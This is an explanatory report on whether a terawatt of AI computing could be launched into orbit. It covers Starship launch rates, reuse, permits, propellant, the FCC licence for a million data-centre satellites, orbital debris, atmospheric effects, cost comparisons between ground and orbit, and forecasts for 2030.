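By SpaceX's figures, putting 100 GW of computing into orbit would take 10,000 launches of its Starship rocket, and a terawatt would take 100,000. Each launch would carry 100 tonnes of satellites, with 100 kW of computing per tonne, for a total of 10 MW. The world put about 3,000 tonnes into orbit in 2025, equivalent to about 30 such launches. SpaceX made 165 orbital launches that year, all with its smaller Falcon rockets.

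Ten thousand launches a year is 27 a day, and 100,000 is one every five minutes. Musk has talked of a later Starship that could carry 200 tonnes, which would halve the count. Heavier satellites would raise it again:

| Computing per tonne | 100 GW, 100-tonne payload | 100 GW, 200-tonne payload | Terawatt, 100-tonne payload | Terawatt, 200-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW (Musk) | 10,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
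| 70 kW (AI1) | 14,300 | 7,100 | 143,000 | 71,000 |
| 50 kW | 20,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| 30 kW | 33,300 | 16,700 | 333,000 | 167,000 |

SpaceX's figure of 100 tonnes may be too high for the dawn-dusk orbit planned for AI1, which passes near the poles. A rocket launched east from Texas starts with about 400 metres per second from Earth's rotation, which a rocket launched over the poles doesn't get. If the figure is for an eastward launch, Starship would carry perhaps 30 tonnes less to AI1's orbit.

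### What Starship has done so far

Starship has two stages. The booster, called Super Heavy, has 33 engines and powers the first two and a half minutes of flight. The upper stage, which SpaceX calls the ship, has six engines and carries the cargo to orbit. SpaceX wants both to fly back to the launch tower, where a pair of mechanical arms would catch them.

SpaceX launched Starship 15 times between April 2023 and November 2026. Foust's *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (2026) explains that the first 13 flights were deliberately suborbital. Flight 12, in May 2026, introduced the current Version 3 and lost its booster, which hit the Gulf of Mexico hard. Xinhua's *SpaceX targets Thursday for new Starship flight test* (2026) gives the two most likely causes of the loss as heat damage to propulsion parts and wrong settings in the engine alarm system. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA),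 which licenses launches, cleared the rocket to fly again in July.

Flight 14 reached orbit on 28 September and released 26 Starlink V3 internet satellites at about 275 km. One of the ship's six engines had failed during ascent, so SpaceX ended the mission after less than two orbits instead of the planned six. On Flight 15, the ship released another 26 satellites on 13 November, circled Earth 14 times and returned to the tower after 22.5 hours, according to Boyle (2026), in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*. The booster diverted to the sea. Boyle reports a fuel-system alarm, while Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Catches a Starship*, reports that the booster was out of position. SpaceX was still investigating.

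If a V3 satellite weighs about two tonnes, Starship has put roughly 100 tonnes of working satellites into orbit in its whole history, or one full load at the planned capacity. Its record on reuse is also short:

| | Booster | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| Catches at the tower | 3 (Flights 5, 7 and 8) | 1 (Flight 15) |
| Repeat flights | 2 | None |
| Fastest turnaround | 131 days, in 2025 | None |

SpaceX has never caught both stages on one flight, and it hasn't caught a booster since March 2025. Musk said in September that a ship and a booster would probably fly again in early 2027, and set a goal of "full reusability with rapid reflight" that year. *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (Wall, 2026) reports his target of 10,000 launches a year by 2030. Starship flew four times in 2026, so to meet it the number of flights would have to grow sevenfold every year,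 to about 28 in 2027, 200 in 2028 and 1,400 in 2029.

### The heat shield

To reach such numbers, SpaceX has to fly the same ship again within about a day. A ship in orbit moves at 7.8 km per second, and each kilogram of it has about 30 megajoules of kinetic energy, roughly seven times what a kilogram of TNT releases. The ship loses nearly all of that energy by falling belly-first through the upper atmosphere. Most of the heat stays in the compressed air ahead of it, but the surface still gets hot enough to ruin a bare steel hull, so some 18,000 ceramic tiles protect it.

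The Space Shuttle also relied on tiles, which technicians inspected after every flight and replaced by hand if damaged. The shortest time between two launches of the same shuttle was 54 days. Smith counts 133 successful returns by five shuttles over 30 years. Starship ought to be easier to maintain, because most of its tiles have the same shape and its steel body tolerates more heat than the shuttle's aluminium one. SpaceX can also take risks with a cargo ship that NASA could not take with a crew.

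Some specialists think better tiles won't be enough. Dan Rasky, a former NASA engineer, called Starship's present heat shield a "dead-end" for full and rapid reuse (Lapointe, 2026, *Starship's Heat Shield Looked Great After Flight 13*). He helped invent the material on which SpaceX based the heat shield of its Dragon capsule, and had studied images of Starship with a former astronaut and a former head of a NASA transition team. Images can show missing or discoloured tiles but not much of what happened underneath. The ship from Flight 15 is the first that SpaceX's engineers can take apart after a return from orbit, so they will soon know far more than Rasky could. If that ship flew again with few repairs, that would be strong evidence against his view.

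### Thirty ships or a thousand

Musk told Patel and Collison in February that 20 to 30 ships could make 10,000 launches a year. He pointed out that airlines fly far more often than that. They make around 100,000 flights a day.

With 30 ships, each would fly 333 times a year, or once every 26 hours. A ship in orbit usually has to wait half a day or a full day until Earth's rotation brings the launch site back under its path. If every mission lasted 22.5 hours, like Flight 15, crews would have less than four hours to inspect the ship, load it with satellites, lift it onto a booster and fill the tanks. With 20 ships, each would have to fly every 17.5 hours, which is possible only if missions last half a day.

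The airline comparison is good evidence that people can organise very frequent flights of complicated machines, but weaker evidence that rockets can withstand the wear. An airliner's engines run for thousands of hours between overhauls, while several of Starship's engines have failed during flights of a few minutes. Airlines also took decades to go from daily flights to a hundred thousand a day.

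If ships wear out sooner than Musk hopes, SpaceX has to build many more. Each ship and booster together need 39 engines:

| Flights before a vehicle wears out | New ships a year for 10,000 launches | New boosters a year | New engines a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 390,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 3,900 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 390 |

A terawatt would need ten times as many of everything. Each vehicle would probably need to fly at least 100 times to make 10,000 launches a year manageable. A factory could then keep up by building about two ships a week, which is plausible, but at 10 flights per ship it would have to build about three a day, which is hardly plausible. SpaceX has flown some Falcon 9 boosters more than 30 times, but they return at much lower speeds than a ship from orbit and don't need a full heat shield.

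Accidents could also limit the number of launches. One failure in 1,000 flights would be an excellent record for a rocket, but at 10,000 flights a year it would mean ten failures a year. A ship returning to Texas passes over land, and Musk said in September that his biggest worry was a ship breaking up there and dropping debris on people, because SpaceX's "popularity would diminish very rapidly".

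### Pads and permits

In May 2026 SpaceX had five Starship pads built or in development, two at Starbase in Texas and three in Florida, according to *Will Starship launch from foreign shores?* The largest planned site is in Vermilion Parish, Louisiana. Fortune (2026) reports that it should have ten pads when complete, and that construction should start in 2027 and the first launch should come in 2029 at the earliest. Musk expects over a dozen towers there and more than 30 flights a day. At SpaceX's figures, 30 flights a day, or 10,950 a year, would be enough to launch 100 GW from this site.

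SpaceX made its 165 launches in 2025 from three pads, an average of 55 each. At that rate, 15 Starship pads could handle 825 launches a year, or about 8 GW of computing. To reach 10,000 launches a year, each pad would have to be used almost twice a day. A tower can be ready again that quickly only if the exhaust does very little damage and the crew can refill the storage tanks within hours.

The orbit also restricts when rockets can leave. A rocket can reach a dawn-dusk orbit efficiently only when Earth's rotation carries its launch site through the plane of that orbit, which happens around dawn and around dusk. If each pad launched once in each of these periods, 10,000 launches a year would need 14 pads and 100,000 would need 137. SpaceX can spread launches over the day by putting some satellites in other orbits, but those satellites would spend more time in Earth's shadow.

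Permits currently allow much less. Satellite Insights counts about 145 approved Starship launches a year in *Starmind: licensed, not proven* (2026), enough for some 1.5 GW at SpaceX's figures. The total consists of:

- 25 at Starbase, which had been limited to five until 2025
- 44 at Kennedy Space Center, approved in January 2026, as reported by Hilotin, in *Fully reusable rockets*
- 76 at the neighbouring Cape Canaveral station.

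SpaceX has asked for far more launches at Starbase. The FAA's *SpaceX Starship Super Heavy Project at the Boca Chica Launch Site* describes a first phase of 100 launches a year and a second of 456, with two landings for every launch. The agency announced an environmental study in October 2026 and invited comments until 7 December. The equivalent study for Kennedy took about 20 months, so a decision on Starbase might come in mid-2028. If the FAA approves 456 launches a year, the national total would rise to 576, enough for almost 6 GW of computing.

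Other projects need those launches too. Wall reports that SpaceX wants 100,000 Starlink V3 satellites. At two tonnes each, they would take 2,000 full launches. If the satellites last five years, replacing them would take 400 launches a year. NASA's Moon landings also need extra flights to refuel a Starship in orbit.

SpaceX flew Starship four times in 2026, far fewer times than its permits allow, so permits aren't holding Starship back today. They could become the tightest limit around 2028 if rapid reuse works.

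### Closing the sky

Before each launch, the FAA works out where debris would fall if the rocket broke up, and keeps aircraft out of that area. In January 2025, Starship's upper stage broke up on Flight 7, and controllers had to divert or hold airliners near the Turks and Caicos Islands. For Flight 9, the agency closed airspace over those islands and part of the Bahamas. It has since cleared more launch paths and returns from orbit to Starbase, after a review that covered the airspace closures they would cause.

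At a few flights a year, airlines can route around the airspace closed for rockets. At 27 launches a day, the FAA would have to manage more than 50 closures a day across a handful of sites, because each flight would need one closure for the launch and the booster's landing minutes later, and another for the ship's landing. Florida and the Gulf have some of the busiest airspace in the Americas. The likely solution is to give rockets permanent corridors and shrink the danger areas as the failure rate falls, but SpaceX can only show a low failure rate by flying hundreds of times. It also proposes to launch only from Monday to Friday during the busier phase at Starbase.

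### Methane and oxygen

One launch takes 5,200 tonnes of propellant for the original Starship and 6,750 for an enlarged one, according to the trade publication Payload. The engines burn about 3.6 tonnes of liquid oxygen for every tonne of liquid methane. Making a tonne of liquid oxygen takes roughly 0.5 megawatt-hours, because a plant has to cool air until it liquefies and then separate the oxygen from the nitrogen.

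| | One launch | 10,000 launches | 100,000 launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | 1,130 to 1,470 tonnes | 11 to 15 million tonnes | 113 to 147 million tonnes |
| Share of US gas output | | 1.5 to 1.9% | 15 to 19% |
| Liquid oxygen | 4,070 to 5,280 tonnes | 41 to 53 million tonnes | 407 to 528 million tonnes |
| Electricity to make the oxygen | 2.0 to 2.6 GWh | 20 to 26 TWh | 204 to 264 TWh |
| The same as constant power | | 2.3 to 3 GW | 23 to 30 GW |

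Methane for 10,000 launches would hardly affect the gas market. Supplying 100,000 would be a serious burden but still possible, which supports Musk's view that there is enough fuel to launch about a terawatt a year from Earth, but that view depends on the satellites being light. At 30 kW per tonne and 100 tonnes per launch, launching a terawatt a year would take at least half of US gas production. A 200-tonne payload on the enlarged rocket would reduce that share to about a third.

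The world probably produces a few hundred million tonnes of industrial oxygen a year, most of it piped as gas to neighboring factories, but published totals are unreliable. An old and often repeated figure of 100 million tonnes looks too low, because the furnaces that turn iron into steel probably use about that much on their own, and blast furnaces and chemical plants add to that. Ten thousand launches would take something like a tenth of the world's production, and 100,000 might take more than all of it. Oxygen is extracted from air, so the limit is how fast companies can build the plants that extract it.

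Most of the propellant plants would have to be built beside the launch pads, because a tanker truck carries only about 20 tonnes. One launch would take at least 260 truckloads, and 27 launches a day would take about 7,000. The Louisiana site will have its own propellant plant and power generation, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *SpaceX Launches New Era of Commercial Spaceflight with $100 Billion Louisiana Campus*. The site would need about 122,000 tonnes of oxygen a day to support 30 daily flights. The largest single air-separation units in the world make around 5,000 tonnes a day, so SpaceX would need about 25 of them and about 2.5 GW to run them, on a coast with few large power plants.

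Satellites that last five years would still produce many times the energy it takes to make and launch them. Burned in an efficient power plant, the methane for one launch would generate about 8.6 GWh, and making the oxygen uses another 2 GWh. That combined energy could run the launch's 10 MW of computing on the ground for six weeks. At 30 kW per tonne, a launch would carry 3 MW of computing, which the same energy could run for five months.

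### The Starmind licence

SpaceX also needs a permit for the satellites themselves from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which controls the radio frequencies that American satellites use. The company applied on 30 January 2026 to launch up to a million orbital data centres, a fleet it now calls Starmind. The FCC's public notice (FCC, 2026) quotes SpaceX describing the fleet as a "first step" towards a civilization that can harness the Sun's full power.

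The FCC granted SpaceX a conditional licence on 25 November. The satellites may fly between 500 and 1,002 km up and will communicate mainly by laser, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. SpaceX may use two radio bands only as a backup for tracking and controlling its satellites. It must coordinate with other operators in those bands, accept interference from them, and stop transmitting at once if it causes harmful interference.

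The licence has four deadlines. The launch counts below assume that each AI1 weighs 1.7 tonnes and that Starship carries 58 at a time, and they leave out replacements:

| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Computing at 120 kW each | Starship launches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 | 0.00012 GW | 1 |
| November 2035 | 100,000 | 12 GW | 1,700 |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | 60 GW | 8,600 |
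| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120 GW | 17,000 |

Even the complete fleet would fall far short of a terawatt, and SpaceX would probably need the FCC's approval for the much larger satellites that a terawatt requires. The FCC's deadlines are the latest acceptable dates, not predictions of when SpaceX will launch. They are also lenient, giving SpaceX twelve years to launch half its satellites. The FCC normally gives an operator six years to launch half and nine to launch all of them.

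Amazon's satellite internet business, its competitor Viasat and the American Astronomical Society objected to the plan over concerns including interference, crowding, debris and environmental harm. SpaceX had answered its critics in March, in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), by stressing the surging demand for AI computing. The FCC approved the plan without an environmental review, according to Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval of SpaceX's 1 Million Data Center* (2026). Pultarova's *Pollution and collision risks* (2026) reports that by December opponents in the United States and abroad were looking for ways to overturn the decision. A court could order the FCC to do the review, which might delay the plan by a year or two, though the delay would matter little if Starship isn't ready by then.

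### A million satellites in the same orbits

About 11,000 Starlink satellites are now in orbit. Starmind would have 90 times as many, and SpaceX would want as many as possible in the narrow set of orbits with nearly constant sunlight.

A million satellites would fit in one dawn-dusk plane between 500 and 1,002 km above the ground, but tightly. A circle at 750 km is 44,700 km long, so a ring of satellites spaced 10 km apart would hold about 4,500. A million would fill more than 220 such rings, each only a little over 2 km above the next. At any point on a ring, a satellite up to 70 metres wide would pass every 1.3 seconds.

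Neighbours in this arrangement travel in the same direction at almost the same speed, so they would drift past each other slowly and could steer apart. Other countries' satellites, old rocket stages and fragments are far more dangerous because they cross the same altitudes at other angles, with closing speeds of 10 km per second or more. SpaceX reported to the FCC that Starlink satellites made about 144,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025. If satellites moved at random, close approaches within a fleet would grow with the square of its size, so 90 times as many satellites would have about 8,000 times as many close approaches. Orderly rings avoid most of that increase as long as every satellite can steer.

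Some satellites will fail, and if only 1% of a million stopped responding, 10,000 dead ones would remain in orbit, nearly as many as the whole Starlink network has today. Drag from the thin upper atmosphere brings a dead satellite down within several years from 500 km, but takes centuries from 1,000 km. A collision at that height would scatter thousands of fragments, each able to destroy another satellite, and in a crowded band debris could build up faster than it falls out of orbit. SpaceX therefore has good reason to fill the lowest orbits first, although satellites there spend slightly more time in shadow and need more propellant to counter drag.

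### Exhaust and ash

The rockets would emit a noticeable amount of carbon dioxide, but not enough to be the deciding limit on launches. A launch that burned all its methane would emit 3,100 to 4,000 tonnes, so 100,000 launches would emit 310 to 400 million tonnes, more than a third of what the world's airliners emit in a year.

Rockets also release much of their exhaust far higher than airliners fly. Each Starship launch produces at least 2,500 tonnes of water vapour, probably more than half of it above the weather. The air there is very dry, and water can stay for years, slightly warming the surface and affecting the ozone layer. The Hunga Tonga volcano put about 150 million tonnes of water into the stratosphere in 2022, raising the total there by around a tenth. A hundred thousand launches a year would add a similar amount annually, and ten thousand would add about a tenth as much. Methane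 engines also make some soot, which absorbs sunlight, but far less than kerosene engines.

Returning satellites may do more harm than the launches. If Starmind's satellites last five years, 200,000 of them, weighing 340,000 tonnes in total, will burn up each year. Meteoroids bring roughly 15,000 tonnes of material into the atmosphere each year, and only a small part of that is aluminium. *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026) reports that the American Astronomical Society named pollution from launches and re-entries among its concerns. SpaceX asked the FCC to let it dispose of some satellites without burning them up, but the FCC postponed that decision. The alternative, parking them in higher orbits, would leave them where a collision could spread debris for centuries.

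## What would a terawatt cost on the ground and in orbit?

At 2026 prices, a terawatt of AI computing would cost about $46 trillion on the ground and $134 trillion in orbit. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. Launches make up more than a third of the orbital price, and reusable rockets could remove most of that, but the satellites would also have to become far cheaper for orbit to match the ground on cost. Analysts disagree by a decade or more about when that could happen.

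### The bill at 2026 prices

Both totals scale up an example from Nishball and colleagues, a cluster of two servers with 16 Nvidia B300 processors that draws 30.5 kW. A terawatt, measured at the racks, would take about 33 million of these clusters.

| | One cluster, ground | One cluster, orbit | Terawatt, ground | Terawatt, orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $0.99 million | $0.98 million | $32 trillion | $32 trillion |
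| Building, power and cooling, or satellite | $0.38 million | $1.5 million | $13 trillion | $49 trillion |
| Launch | | $1.6 million | | $52 trillion |
| Total (rounded) | $1.4 million | $4.1 million | $46 trillion | $134 trillion |

The world invests around $30 trillion a year in everything from homes to factories. A terawatt on the ground would cost as much as a year and a half of that investment, and a terawatt in orbit would cost as much as four and a half years of it. On the four-year path, the 454 GW added in the last year would cost $21 trillion, even on the ground.

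Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). At $46 billion per gigawatt, that would buy about 16 GW if every dollar went into AI data centres. Their third-quarter spending was 84% higher than a year before. In October they had given only qualitative guidance for 2027, but growth at that rate would bring the total to about $1.3 trillion, enough for 29 GW. To reach $21 trillion in 2030, their spending would have to more than double every year. Supply also limits them. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside companies were late in delivering capacity.

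Investors would also need enough customers. A gigawatt can now earn $12 billion a year. For a terawatt to earn at the same rate, customers would have to spend $12 trillion a year, a tenth of world output.

These are purchase prices, and the owner would also have to keep replacing chips. BCG includes 20 years of replacements, power and maintenance, and estimates a cost of $230 million to $300 million per megawatt on the ground and $660 million to $750 million in orbit. A terawatt would therefore cost at least $230 trillion on the ground and $660 trillion in orbit.

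Some of these prices should fall with scale. The wafers for a gigawatt are worth about $3 billion, while the finished servers and networking cost $32 billion. The difference pays for packaging, assembly, other parts and several companies' profits, so a very large buyer could save a lot by designing its own chips. Mass production should also make satellites cheaper.

Ground sites may become more expensive, especially if equipment makers have to build new factories to supply them. Newer chips also cost more per watt, although they do more computing. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) gives a cost of $35 billion to $60 billion for a gigawatt site. But Nvidia's chief executive has said that a new one could cost nearly $100 billion, about half of it for computing, according to *5年内逼近，10年内超越地面数据中心！这家投行搭了太空数据中心的成本模型* (龙). At that price, a terawatt on the ground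 would cost nearly $100 trillion.

### What a kilogram costs to launch

If SpaceX reaches its target of 100 kW per tonne, a terawatt of satellites will weigh 10 million tonnes. Launching them would cost $15 trillion at $1,500 per kilogram and $1 trillion at $100. Heavier satellites would raise the bill in proportion:

| Mass of a terawatt | $1,500/kg | $250/kg | $100/kg | $50/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
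| 10 million tonnes (Musk) | $15 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| 14 million tonnes (AI1) | $21 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| 33 million tonnes (Nishball and colleagues) | $50 trillion | $8.3 trillion | $3.3 trillion | $1.7 trillion |

If the satellites last five years, the operator will have to pay a fifth of this again every year.

Even the present launch price is uncertain. Brown (2026) points out in *Sending a kilogram to orbit cost roughly $55,000* that published figures for the Shuttle, Falcon and Starship measure different things. For Falcon 9 alone, the consulting firm Bain & Company uses about $600 per kilogram, Nishball and colleagues use $1,400 to $1,800, and a comparison in *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) implies a public price of about $3,400. The lowest figure is probably close to what a launch costs SpaceX, which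 is the relevant cost for its own satellites. The highest is what a customer pays for a whole rocket.

Forethought estimates Starship's cost by dividing the price of building a ship and booster, $90 million together, by the number of times they fly, then adding the cost of operating each flight. It assumes a payload of 150 tonnes. SpaceX's present figure is 100 tonnes, which raises every result by half:

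| Flights per vehicle | Cost per flight | Per kg, 150 tonnes | Per kg, 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $14 million | $93 | $140 |
| 25 | $7.6 million | $51 | $76 |
| 50 | $4.8 million | $32 | $48 |
| 100 | $2.9 million | $19 | $29 |

Getting to $100 would therefore take 10 to 25 flights per vehicle, and more for the dawn-dusk orbit, to which Starship can carry less. No ship has yet flown twice. Forethought expects about $228 per kilogram if SpaceX reuses only the booster. Deutsche Bank's analysts are less optimistic about the early years. 龙 reports that they assume $4,933 per kilogram while SpaceX still discards ships, $398 with partial reuse, $170 with full reuse and eventually $32.

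### Why two models disagree by a decade

Nishball and colleagues calculate that running one processor for an hour in 2026 costs $2.49 on the ground and $10.91 in orbit, or 4.4 times as much. They expect orbit to be about 30% more expensive by the early 2030s and the two costs to be equal around 2040. If construction on the ground stalls, they expect the costs to be nearly equal by the early 2030s.

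Forethought compares the five-year cost of a gigawatt on the ground and in orbit. Every case includes $25.6 billion of computing hardware. The three ground scenarios cost $36.8 billion to $42.5 billion. Orbit costs $48.2 billion if launches cost $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. In May 2026, Forethought thought orbit could become competitive within three to five years if Starship's development stayed on track.

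| Assumption | Nishball and colleagues | Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Launch price per kg | About $1,600, falling to $250 | $250, $100 or $50 |
| Satellite hardware per kW, without chips | About $49,000 in 2026 | About $6,000 in the $100 scenario, with spares (estimate) |
| Life of a satellite | 5 years, or 10 from 2032 | 5 years |
| Life of a ground site | 15 years | 20 years |
| Failures in orbit | 20% spare processors | 9% of chips a year |
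| Yearly cost of capital | 15% in orbit at first, 10.3% on the ground | No interest in its comparison of power costs |
| Power on Earth per kWh | 8.7 cents | 13 to 46 cents off the grid |

To see which assumptions matter most, one can start with the 2026 satellite in Nishball and colleagues and move it step by step towards Forethought's middle scenario. The results are approximate, and each row keeps the changes above it:

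| Change | Orbital cost per processor-hour |
|---|---|
| None | $10.91 |
| Launch at $100 per kg | $7.10 |
| Satellite hardware at $6,000 per kW | $3.70 |
| Same cost of capital as on the ground | $3.40 |
| Ground control shared by a large fleet | $3.10 |
| Same allowance for failures as on the ground | $2.60 |

If only launches became cheaper, a terawatt in orbit would still cost almost three times as much as one on the ground. Cheaper satellites matter about as much as cheaper launches but get far less attention. Deutsche Bank reportedly puts satellite hardware at $50,000 per kilowatt now and expects $13,000 in 2029. Forethought's middle scenario requires about half that 2029 price.

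Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, puts the same point as a formula. Before the costs of communications and operations, orbit can compete only if

(L + B) × m ≤ C

where L is the launch price per kilogram, B is the cost of building a kilogram of satellite, m is the satellite's mass per kilowatt and C is the cost of ground infrastructure per kilowatt. With m at 40 kg and C between $10,000 and $40,000, launching and building together must cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. At AI1's 14 kg, the allowance rises to between $700 and $2,900. The satellite in Nishball and colleagues costs about $1,500 per kilogram just to build.

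Radiators affect both sides of this formula, but their mass matters less as launches get cheaper. Forethought estimates that very heavy radiators would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt if launch costs $250 per kilogram, and $1.7 billion if it costs $50.

Satellite failures raise the cost of computing in orbit, whatever the launch price. Turyshev calculates that if 10% of satellites fail each year, a five-year fleet costs 27% more per unit of work delivered. If chips on the ground also improve by 20% a year, the orbital fleet falls behind, and the combined penalty is 93%. BCG finds that, after a decade of progress, computing in orbit would cost 1.8 times as much as on the ground with a 30% failure rate, and 1.5 times as much with a 10% rate.

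*Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports from Turyshev's later work that replacing only the computers and keeping the solar panels would cut the mass launched by 43% but the cost per calculation by only 10%, because the new chips are so expensive.

Free sunlight doesn't save much either, because electricity at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour accounts for about 18 cents of the $2.49 that a processor-hour costs on the ground. Tomaswick reports that in Turyshev's later analysis, orbit is still 19 to 29% more expensive with launches at $100 per kilogram and reaches parity only when power on Earth costs about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. Onsite gas power costs less than that, at 11 to 17 cents.

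### Objections to the models

Forethought also calculates that solar power in orbit costs the same as off-grid power on Earth when launch costs $250 per kilogram, but this threshold is too high because it counts only the cost of installation. For each kilowatt of constant power, Forethought compares $1,198 of orbital hardware weighing 17.6 kg with $5,590 of solar panels, batteries and gas backup on the ground. The orbital array lasts only five years, so if the ground panels and turbines last 20 years and the batteries ten, the threshold falls to about $40, or $90 with interest at 10%. A much lighter array, which nobody has built, would raise it to between $135 and $240. The comparison of whole data centres accounts for these lifespans by spreading the cost of ground equipment over 20 years.

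One reader also objected that the allowance for satellite hardware was implausibly low, and pointed out that a ground operator can keep using old chips or sell them, while a satellite has to come down at the end of its life. These are strong objections because the result depends heavily on cheap satellites. Another reader argued that cooling on Earth costs about $0.7 billion per gigawatt, well below Forethought's figure of around $3 billion. At launch costs of $100 per kilogram, a correction of that size would remove most of orbit's $2.6 billion advantage over a grid-connected site.

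Correcting for Earth's infrared would add only about 1% to the total cost of orbit. The report's author also agreed that winter would make off-grid solar on Earth more expensive than the model allowed, which strengthens the case for orbit. A reader of Forethought's newsletter gave less than a 5% chance of $100 launches or daily Starship flights by 2032, but offered no calculation.

The model by Nishball and colleagues may overestimate near-term costs in orbit. It starts with nearly standard servers on a small satellite, which they acknowledge is too small to be economical. SpaceX's much larger AI1, with Nvidia's lighter rack, should cost less per kilowatt. Their long-term launch price of $250 is also well above what Starship could reach with frequent reuse.

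Other assumptions in their model are optimistic. They call both scenarios upside cases because they assume that engineers largely solve radiation and reliability problems by about 2040 and that chip production grows much faster than confirmed plans. They also assume that satellites launched from 2032 last ten years, which depends on repairs in orbit.

Other forecasts disagree about whether orbit will become cheaper than the ground. Bain & Company thinks orbit costs about 50% more per kilowatt today and could become cheaper by the mid-2030s, but its premium is small partly because it assumes a low launch price. 龙 reports that Deutsche Bank leaves out the chips, which cost about the same in both places, and finds that everything else costs six times as much in orbit now, 1.2 times as much in 2029 and less than on the ground by 2032. Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive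 Enough to Make Space Cheap* also leaves out computing and gives $75 per watt in orbit against $17 on the ground. BCG expects orbit to remain at least 10% more expensive even if launches, satellites and reliability all improve greatly.

### Why a shortage on the ground would matter

Companies will not put gigawatts of computing into orbit while building on the ground is cheaper and there is still room. If the ground filled up, orbital capacity could grow before it became as cheap as capacity on the ground, but only if customers would pay enough to cover the higher cost. A gigawatt that earns $12 billion to $13 billion a year brings in about $2.70 per processor-hour. At a cost of $10.91 per processor-hour, an orbital operator would lose money even if there were no room left on Earth.

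Even an owner with idle chips would lose money by launching them at 2026 prices. The satellite, launch and operations cost $6.65 an hour, not counting the processors. If launch and satellite prices fell as far as Deutsche Bank expects in the next few years, that cost could drop below $2.70, and launching idle chips would make sense. A company that earned $50 billion a year from each gigawatt could afford to put its chips in orbit now, but it could also outbid almost anyone for a site on the ground.

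That competition for sites would raise prices on the ground, but they could rise a lot before orbit became cheaper. If infrastructure on the ground cost three times as much as it does now, a processor-hour would cost about $3.25. That is close to the cost in orbit in the early 2030s, assuming orbit is then 30% more expensive than the ground is today.

For this reason, Nishball and colleagues base their "Elon Musk" scenario on a shortage of room on the ground. In it, yearly additions on the ground peak in 2028 and then stay low for decades while chip production keeps growing, so hundreds of gigawatts of chips go into orbit each year. Bain & Company likewise considers a sustained slowdown in construction on the ground the strongest sign that demand for orbit is coming. A chip shortage would reduce that demand, because there would be room on the ground for the chips that exist.

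Some orbital computing could make sense even if it costs more than computing on the ground. BCG expects governments to pay extra to process sensitive data without sending it through other countries, and it expects satellite operators to process their images in orbit. SpaceX also has a reason to accept early losses. Forethought expects SpaceX to be the only cheap heavy-lift launch company for several years, so SpaceX could use that time to build up production and secure the best orbits.

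## What do forecasts for 2030 say, and how have earlier ones fared?

Most forecasters expect the world to have around 200 GW of data centre capacity in 2030, about twice what it has now. The highest estimates from research groups and industry analysts are 330 to 340 GW, about a third of a terawatt. Among earlier forecasts, a well-known 2023 estimate of AI's power use was too low, while a 1999 forecast of the internet's electricity use was far too high.

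### How forecasters get their numbers

The simplest forecasts extend a trend. Epoch AI estimated that the power needed for the largest AI training runs would grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year and reach 4 to 16 GW by 2030, but it did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much. The result also depends heavily on which trend is extended. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the record power capacity of a single data centre had doubled every 10 months. If that continued from today's record of about a gigawatt, one site would have more than 30 GW by the end of 2030, twice the top of the range for training runs.

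Counting announced sites can give very large totals. The IET, a British engineering institution, says about 140 proposed data centres in Britain would together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand. The IEA found the same in some of the main growth markets, as 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026) reported. As in the grid queues, many of these projects are duplicates or will never be built. Satellite images in the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* show that builders had cleared land or begun construction at only about a fifth of the American data centre projects with planned onsite gas plants.

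Forecasters can avoid most of this by counting only projects that are clearly going ahead. The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite, with a projected capacity of around 50 GW (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). Such a count is useful for the next two years but too low for 2030, because developers haven't yet announced many of the sites they will open by then. Nishball and colleagues therefore included capacity that has not yet been identified in their upside figure of 338 GW outside China.

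In January 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, published a forecast based on the supply of AI chips. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) quotes the result as 68 GW of AI data centres worldwide by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030. Counting chips avoids counting the same site twice, but RAND assumed that chip supply would keep growing exponentially. The forecast predates the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which developed around the end of 2025 and which the IEA expects to last at least through 2027.

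CSIS's *The AI Power Surge*, from early 2025, projects spending from recent trends, works out how many processors it would buy if the price of computing fell by 48% a year, and calculates the power they would draw. In its fastest scenario, power demand from generative AI in the US grows from 4 GW in 2024 to 84 GW in 2030. The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that the power needed to match one Nvidia H100 will fall from 1,400 watts to 249 by 2030, or about 25% a year. If it fell by 30% a year, the same computing would need a third less power in 2030.

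The IEA models demand by estimating how much people will use AI and how much electricity each use will take. Both are changing very fast. The IEA says the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while newer uses such as AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. To allow for this uncertainty, the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gives three alternatives to its base case: Lift-Off, High Efficiency and Headwinds.

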